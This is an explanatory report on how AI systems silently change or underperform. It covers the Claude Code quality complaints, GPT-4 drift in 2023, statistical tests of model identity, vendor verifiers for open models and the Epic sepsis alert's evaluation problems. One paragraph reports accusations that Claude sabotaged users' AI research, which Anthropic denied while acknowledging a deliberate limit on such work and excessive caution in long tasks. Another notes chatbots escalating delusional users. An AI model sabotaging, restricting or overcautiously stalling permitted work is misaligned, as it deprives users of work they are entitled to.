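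Automated tests can miss this kind of decline because clumsily written code can still pass them. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark.

According to InfoQ, the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit only partly. Her analysis appeared before the length limits existed, and the cases her script caught began to rise after 8 March, more than two weeks before the caching bug. Of the three causes, only the lower default effort could explain the decline for most of March. Yet a commenter in Cherny's thread who claimed to have written the report had set effort to the maximum. If that commenter was the author,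 the new default doesn't explain the decline either.

Cherny raised the separate objection that a display setting had removed the reasoning from the transcripts stored on users' computers, so an analysis of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This weakens the report's claims about how deeply Claude was thinking, but not its counts of reads and edits.

Daily trackers such as MarginLab's do test the product, because they run tasks through Claude Code itself. The length limits lasted four days, or 200 of MarginLab's tasks, and the thresholds in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* imply that a sample of that size can only reveal a change of at least six or seven points. The tracker would probably have missed the caching bug at any sample size, since benchmark tasks don't normally sit idle for an hour.

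Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports a baseline pass rate of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7, and attributes the difference to the better model. But Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.7 is "xhigh", which is higher than its default for Opus 4.6. If the tracker used the defaults, some of the 11-point gain may come from this product setting rather than the model. Brown also sells access to competing models, which gives him an interest in showing that any one of them can decline.

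### Telling a fault from ordinary grumbling

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Many were vague. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one user who found the program "superficial and stupid" and another who found it slow. Lower effort should have made it faster, although cache misses could have slowed it down.

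When Cherny replied to Laurenzo's report on 6 April, the lower default and the caching bug were both active. He explained the documented settings and asked a user who still saw a decline to submit a report, so the team could check whether there was a fault or the behaviour was "within variance". Another user posted five report numbers. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, because people have complained of declining models ever since GPT-4, often without providing any. But four days later Anthropic fixed a real bug. After the post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

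Some complaints came from people whom the three changes should not have affected. In Cherny's thread, one commenter had noticed the decline while using Opus 4.6 through Copilot, a rival assistant, and another while using it through pi, an independent harness. Either these users had bad luck or harder tasks, or Anthropic's account is missing a cause.

Such users could serve as a comparison group. Suppose that complaints per 10,000 sessions rise from 20 to 35 in Claude Code and from 20 to 27 among people who use the same model through other products. The second rise gives a rough measure of general discontent, and the difference between the two may be due to Claude Code:

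(35 − 20) − (27 − 20) = 8

The method assumes that bad publicity affects both groups equally, which is doubtful when the headlines name only Claude Code.

Specific complaints, such as that Claude forgets its reasons after a break, are more useful because engineers can try to reproduce them. Anthropic credits reproducible examples and reports sent with the /feedback command for its fixes. But users often lack the records to be specific. The commenter who claimed to have written Laurenzo's report warned that Claude Code deletes its session logs after 20 days by default, so by April most people could no longer compare its work with its work in January. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, nobody may notice a drop in quality until three tasks later.

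Claude's own explanation of its behaviour is poor evidence. In November 2026 users accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research and, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), a range of other work. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* reports that some accusations were based on Claude's own statements. Drew Breunig, a startup founder, objected that a model confronted after a disappointing session will generally apologise, whether or not its choices were bad. Anthropic denied any sabotage but acknowledged an earlier bug that had degraded answers about AI research, a deliberate limit on such work in a newer model, and excessive caution in long tasks. Claude also wrote the text of Laurenzo's report, but anyone with the session logs can check its counts of reads and edits.

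## Software that depends on a model's undocumented output habits

Companies that sent their own requests to Claude's API avoided Anthropic's changes to Claude Code, but their software can still break when the model's replies change. Software that reads those replies comes to depend on habits that the provider never promised to keep, such as starting directly with the answer or writing "yes" in lower case.

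Software engineers know the general pattern as Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright of Google. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* explains that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of an interface, whatever the documentation promises. No provider can test every observable behaviour, so people will always rely on some behaviour of a widely used model that its provider hasn't tested. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, is fairly relaxed about this because people complain when something breaks, usually quickly, though this doesn't help with breaks that nobody notices.

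*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, for example by reading it from a log file. Even an improvement to the model can harm these systems. Suppose a spam filter scores messages too low, so that 95% of those with a score of 0.6 are spam. Another team notices this and writes a program that deletes every message scoring 0.6 or higher. When the filter's owners correct the scores, 0.6 comes to mean a 60% chance of spam, and the program deletes more genuine mail.

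Inside one company, access controls can reveal who uses a model. The provider of a commercial model knows which customers have accounts but not how their programs read the model's replies, so in practice almost every such program is an undeclared consumer.

### A correct answer that no longer runs

Suppose an online shop's software asks a model for a short Python function, tells it to return only code, and runs the reply immediately. This works for months. Then an update makes the model put three backticks and the word "python" on a line above the code, and three more backticks below it. Chat apps use these marks to display code in a box, so the update is an improvement for people who read the reply in a chat window. But when the shop's software runs the reply, Python stops at the first line with a syntax error, even though the function is correct.

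A test of programming ability would miss this fault if it extracted the code from the reply before running it. The repair can also create a new dependency. If the shop's engineers delete the first and last lines of every reply, their software will work until another update drops the marks, and then it will delete two lines of real code. Removing the marks only when they are present is safer.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

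OpenAI's models changed in this way in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. They sent both versions the same prompts at a low temperature to limit random variation. For the programming task, they used 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically, and asked for only the code. They submitted each reply unedited and counted it as directly executable if it was valid Python and passed LeetCode's tests. They also repeated the count after removing any text that was not code.

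| Version | Accepted as received | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

In June GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26, but only five of its replies would have run in the shop's software, down from 26. The drop in usable replies is too large to be chance, though with so few problems the rise in correct solutions could be.

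The June version of GPT-4 worked better with some other software. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program that was built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, and needs each reply in a fixed format. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the program could not read it. The program's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the June version.

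A smaller change could have done more lasting damage. When the researchers asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter. A program that treats "[yes]" as yes and anything else as no would have recorded nearly every answer as no, without an error message. The shop would notice its syntax error the same day, but this fault could last until somebody questioned the lack of yes answers.

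### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Much of the argument about the study concerned prime numbers. In the revised version, the researchers asked about 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and prompted the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 did not show its steps as instructed, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which guarantees a score of about 50% because half the numbers were composite.

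In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it affects which of those capabilities the model displays. The first version of the study, which they were criticising, tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would get full marks and one that always guessed "composite" would get none. When they tried 500 composites, all four model versions seemed mostly to be guessing. They also objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed.

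The revised study answered both objections, and the gap on primes remained. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could easily rule those out when it wrote out its steps, but that does not show that it could test a hard number. The critics were right about programming, since GPT-4's code was no worse in June and may have been better. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

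The owner of a dependent program can adapt to changed behaviour with a new prompt or a more tolerant parser (the part of the program that reads the reply), but lost ability requires a different model. The program fails in either case until someone repairs it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changes in behaviour can break deployed code. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, also doubted the decline but considered the lack of release notes a serious problem for developers.

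### Changes behind an unchanged name

The two versions that Chen and colleagues compared had different names, so a customer could choose between them while both were available. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Providers often name individual versions, or snapshots, and also offer an alias, such as "gpt-5", which they can redirect to a newer version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

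*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusional thinking. It compared results for GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 with another team's results from mid-August. In August, harmful behaviours such as escalation were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviours were more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, had hardly changed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and another AI model graded the responses. OpenAI's update of 3 October, which was meant to improve such conversations, might explain the reversal if it had reached the API by the time of the October tests.

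Evidence that a model has changed while keeping the same dated snapshot name is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o's judgements influenced the preferences of AI agents. In May 2026 the effect appeared clearly in eight runs under the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In June it was exactly zero in all eight. The researchers conclude that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but a fault in their software could also produce exact zeros, for example if a parser no longer recognised the replies.

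*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises studies of drift for not stating how small a change they could have detected. Chen and colleagues did, however, measure the random variation on one task, which helps readers judge how much of the reported change was noise. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while repeated runs of the same version differed by 2.8% in March and 7.0% in June.

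### Statistical tests of model identity

A user can test whether two services run the same model without knowing anything about their hardware or software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from both services and count the positions at which two replies contain the same token. In simplified form, the test computes:

*D* = *A*₁₁ + *A*₂₂ − 2 × *A*₁₂

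*A*₁₁ is the average agreement between two replies from the first service, *A*₂₂ the same for the second service, and *A*₁₂ the average agreement between a reply from one and a reply from the other. Suppose two replies from the same service agree at 12 positions on average, and replies from different services agree at nine:

*D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If both services ran the same model, *D* would differ from zero only by chance. To judge whether 6 is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often *D* is at least 6.

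In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged eleven services as producing different outputs from Meta's published weights. At the simulations' 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag one or two by chance alone.

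The test was much weaker at detecting a change to 16-bit precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports statistical power below 20% for quantized versions of smaller models. It also reports that different serving software could make two copies of the same model look different, so a positive result doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to monitor models. A program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate, so the program compares their averages over time. At one request an hour, this costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

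Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open models, whose weights anyone can download, though hosts of open models also made up most of the sample. They found none on 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed the details of a change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

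At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same first token every time for most prompts, so a small change to the model has no visible effect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the reply varies even at zero temperature. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the reply then stops varying. To find such prompts, they send random ones three times each and keep those that get different replies. The method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the text of replies, and they tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

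These tests work best when a change affects every request. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a monitor sending one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether any particular program will break. Contracts may discourage outside testing as well. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or ban competitive use in terms broad enough to cover it.

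### One open model from several providers

When a model's weights are public, customers can choose among companies that offer it under the same name. Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, noticed that these companies' versions of it differed in their tool calls. Each call must name a function and give its arguments in an exact format, so a misplaced bracket can make it unusable.

In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company reports "significant differences" between vendors and warns that customers who choose by speed and price may overlook them. The verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide to a version with 2,000 prompts, describes two main scores. Schema accuracy checks whether the arguments of a tool call have the declared format. Trigger similarity measures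 whether the vendor's copy calls a tool in the same cases as the official one:

*F*₁ = 2 × *B* / (2 × *B* + *V* + *O*)

*B* is the number of prompts on which both the official API and the vendor's copy make a call, *V* the number on which only the vendor's copy does, and *O* the number on which only the official API does. If the official API makes a call on 1,000 prompts, and the vendor's copy makes one on 900 of those and on 100 others, the score is 1,800 / 2,000, or 0.90.

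The published test of November 2025 used a temperature of 1, at which a model's decisions vary from run to run. Even the official API would not match its own earlier results perfectly, so a vendor's score of 0.90 means little unless we know how closely the official API matches itself. Schema accuracy measures only whether a call has the right format, so a call that books the wrong date can still pass. Moonshot has an interest in the result because it sells access to its own API, but anyone can run the test.

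Small differences matter because an AI agent may make many calls in one task. If 98% of calls are valid and errors are independent, the chance of completing 50 calls without an invalid one is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Poor results can come from the chat template, the file that arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model receives, as well as from cheaper hardware or less precise weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who ran the verifier on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, traces part of the problem to the template and advises using copies of Kimi K2 with a corrected one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor to the verifier, which includes long answers because short tests can hide the effects of quantization. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to test models so they can find faults before customers do.

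### What version pinning leaves open

Pinning means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias, so that the program does not switch to the provider's next release until the program's owner changes the name. It is the simplest protection against an update like GPT-4's in June 2023. Sculley and colleagues recommended a similar practice within companies, keeping a frozen copy of another system's output until someone has vetted the new one. They warned that the frozen copy goes stale and that maintaining several versions costs money.

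All nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the server is running the system the developer evaluated. Some verification is technically possible for some kinds of service. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that the version is identical.

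A pinned model name does not protect against serving faults like Anthropic's in 2025. Output can also differ by host, because Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

Pinned model versions also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, so customers who had pinned the same model had deadlines 143 days apart. When a pin expires, a customer who has ignored every release in between has to adapt to all the changes at once, with no more choice than ChatGPT's users had when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

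### What contract tests can and cannot catch

A contract test checks a property that one program needs from another. The shop could send 300 typical requests to a new model version and check that every reply runs as Python without editing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", which run such checks automatically and block a new version that fails until someone has reviewed it. A gate needs a pinned version, because an alias switches customers to the new model at the same time as the test.

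Comparing the versions request by request can reveal changes that their average scores miss. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed, and between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes counting how often two versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a human. *RADE* acknowledges that this misses changes within a type. For example, if the old version tells a customer that returns are free for 30 days and the new one says 14, the change isn't counted because both versions answered.

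Rare failures can also slip through. If 1% of replies now contain formatting marks, the chance that all 300 test replies are clean is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If all 300 replies in a test are clean, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely, but at 10,000 requests a day, a rate just below 1% still means nearly 100 failures a day. A very strict test, on the other hand, can block a useful update over a harmless extra blank line.

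The hardest faults to test for come from habits that nobody has listed. The shop's engineers probably would not have thought to test for backticks before the first reply that contained them. The problem is worse for undeclared consumers, because the people who maintain them may not know that the numbers their software reads come from a model.

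## A hospital sepsis alert and what its accuracy figure measured

Most of the AI faults described so far began with an update or a configuration change. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, was weak from the start. Its developer could cite a respectable accuracy figure, but in 2024 researchers at one large hospital reported that predictions made before clinicians had begun to act were no better than guessing.

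Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. An alert does not reduce that delay if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

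### From the patient record to an alert

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model takes vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from the patient's record, including antibiotics. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes throughout the stay.

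Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and that Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose six.

### AUC, sensitivity and positive predictive value

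The usual accuracy figure for such a model is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold.

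Two other measures, sensitivity and positive predictive value, describe how the alerts perform. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raises an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who develop sepsis.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured all three at Michigan Medicine, using 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The table is derived from their counts.

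| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

Positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff had to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Because sepsis is uncommon, the percentage of stays classified correctly would be a poor guide to the model's performance. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

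The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's information sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said its definition matters less to hospitals and patients.

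In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, an Epic spokesperson objected that the study used a threshold that flags many patients and left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The threshold cannot explain the low AUC, and the study's threshold of six was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. Local tuning might have helped, but the study doesn't show how much.

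Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics promptly. These patients are the best argument for the model, since an alert might have helped them. But the model raised alerts during 6,971 hospital stays, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 patients for each of the 183.

### How the score can follow the doctor

An invented patient shows how a model can appear to predict sepsis without giving the doctor any useful warning.

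| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Patient arrives | 2 |
| 10:30 | Doctor suspects an infection, orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:45 | Model takes in the new orders | 9 |
| 11:30 | Patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 12 |
| 15:00 | Patient gets worse | 30 |

Evaluators usually take the patient's highest score before a chosen time and compare it with the alert threshold, here six. If they use the whole stay, the highest score is 30 and the model has detected the case. If they stop when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, the highest score is 9 and the model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning. If they stop when the doctor orders the blood culture, the highest score is 4 and the model has missed the case.

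Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. Antibiotics are the obvious example, but a laboratory test can have the same effect, since it appears in the record only if somebody thought it was worth ordering.

Kamran and colleagues tested for this with 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that clinicians had begun to act: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An evaluation that runs until the patient meets the criteria therefore usually includes some time after clinicians have begun to act.

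| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the stays involved sepsis, so a patient with an alert at the point shown in the last row was hardly more likely to develop it than one picked at random.

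A lactate test is weak evidence that a clinician suspected sepsis, however. It was the first of the four orders in nearly half the sepsis stays, but 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, which are ready-made bundles of tests and treatments, so some clinicians may not have had sepsis in mind. A blood culture is stronger evidence of suspicion, so 0.53 may be the fairer figure, though it is still close to guessing.

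Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders for tests and medicines on record at the first of the four orders, and 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any of the four orders, a drop of 0.09. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, leaving the alert of little help when doctors needed it. Roughly three fifths of that drop may come from the harder task, and the rest from the model's dependence on what clinicians had already done.

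Other hospitals had similar trouble with early warning. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the original version in two county emergency departments. The model's sensitivity was 14.7%, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

### Epic's reply and the evidence on deaths

Epic replied to Kamran and colleagues that other hospitals had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This is reasonable, because an alert with a poor AUC could still save lives, for instance by making a busy team reconsider a patient whose test results have just arrived.

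Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with this model. It compared the periods before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are paying more attention to sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 20 deaths in one year, then 150 cases and 20 deaths in the next, because it now records 50 mild cases it would previously have overlooked. The odds of death fall from 20:80 to 20:130, or by 38%, even though the same number of patients died.

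### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, more than a year before Kamran and colleagues published their results. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Its inputs still include medicines given to the patient, so label leakage remains possible.

Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi, in which the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. A larger comparison, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), examined 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The new version's AUC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Counting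 only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is strong evidence that Epic fixed much of the original problem.

The alerts are still often wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of the total.

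The definition of sepsis also leaves out some patients. The study used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and it counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a patient's sepsis, the study would count that patient as not having it and a correct alert as a false alarm. An early warning matters most for these patients, and Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover them.

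Alerts can also influence the data used to judge them, because a doctor who sees one may order the culture that helps to confirm the case. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the retrained model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US, without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits and stays, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order.

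Easy cases partly explain the high overall figure. About 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them probably never looked like sepsis cases. Among those admitted to hospital, the group doctors are more likely to need help with, the AUC was 0.75.

At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3, which may still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories drawn from eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a doctor on a ward has more distractions than someone reading a case history for a study.

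### One score for a stay or one for each prediction

A patient's highest score during a hospital stay can be a misleading summary even if evaluators choose the right cut-off. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions a day, and staff have to respond to alerts as they come.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version both ways on the same 31,951 stays. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. For each hour of each stay, they then took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

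Part of the difference comes from length of stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed under five hours, while those with it stayed nearly a week, so those without it had less time to produce a high score by chance. Evaluating each stay as a whole also discards false alerts that a sepsis patient triggers long before the illness begins.

The 0.62 is lower than other results of this kind. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four. The hospitals in the preprint used Epic's general version without retraining it, which may explain some of the gap. The 0.62 is also an average of results from separate hours of the stay, which is a harder test than pooling all predictions if risk is highest soon after arrival.

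Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours so that staff receive fewer of them, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this practice. In the preprint, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53. An early false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert.

### How many hospitals check

A hospital can find out how well a model works on its own patients only by testing it on them. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of those hospitals had checked models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

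*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, adds data from the 2024 survey, in which 71% of hospitals used such models.

| Check reported by users in 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

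Chang and colleagues report that 80% of users checked their models for accuracy in 2023 and 73% for bias, well above Nong's figures from the same survey. The two analyses probably used different standards for what counts as checking. Only 63% of users had checked all or most of their models for accuracy that year, and 44% for bias, which is close to what Nong found. By this stricter standard, hospitals improved considerably in a year.

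Very few hospitals said they checked nothing. Far more didn't know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and if those that test their models were more likely to respond, the true rates of testing are lower. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for differences such as size and region, but this cannot correct for differences in diligence.

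Hospitals may also be checking the wrong models. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models that predict inpatient risks than models that automate billing, perhaps because they assume administrative tools are less risky. Billing was the fastest-growing use in the 2024 survey. Among hospitals that used models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

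### Poor performance and unmeasured performance

The original model performed poorly at Michigan Medicine, but its performance at hospitals that had never tested it was unknown. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's result gave other hospitals a good reason to test the model, but it did not prove that the model performed poorly there.

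A hospital that has not tested the model needs to do so, preferably with a silent test like Mass General Brigham's. If the result is poor, the hospital can change the threshold, retrain the model, replace it or switch it off. Many hospitals still had reason to run a test in August 2025, when, according to Epic, more than 100 health-care organisations were using the original version.

The surveys can't reliably separate these two groups because they have no question about when in the stay a hospital measured accuracy. If Michigan Medicine had measured it only over whole stays, it would have found an AUC of 0.87, and the model's poor performance before treatment would have remained a latent fault. The hospital could still have truthfully reported that it had evaluated the model.

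Small hospitals face a further difficulty. One with 1,000 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 3% sees about 30 cases. If the model catches 18 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.18

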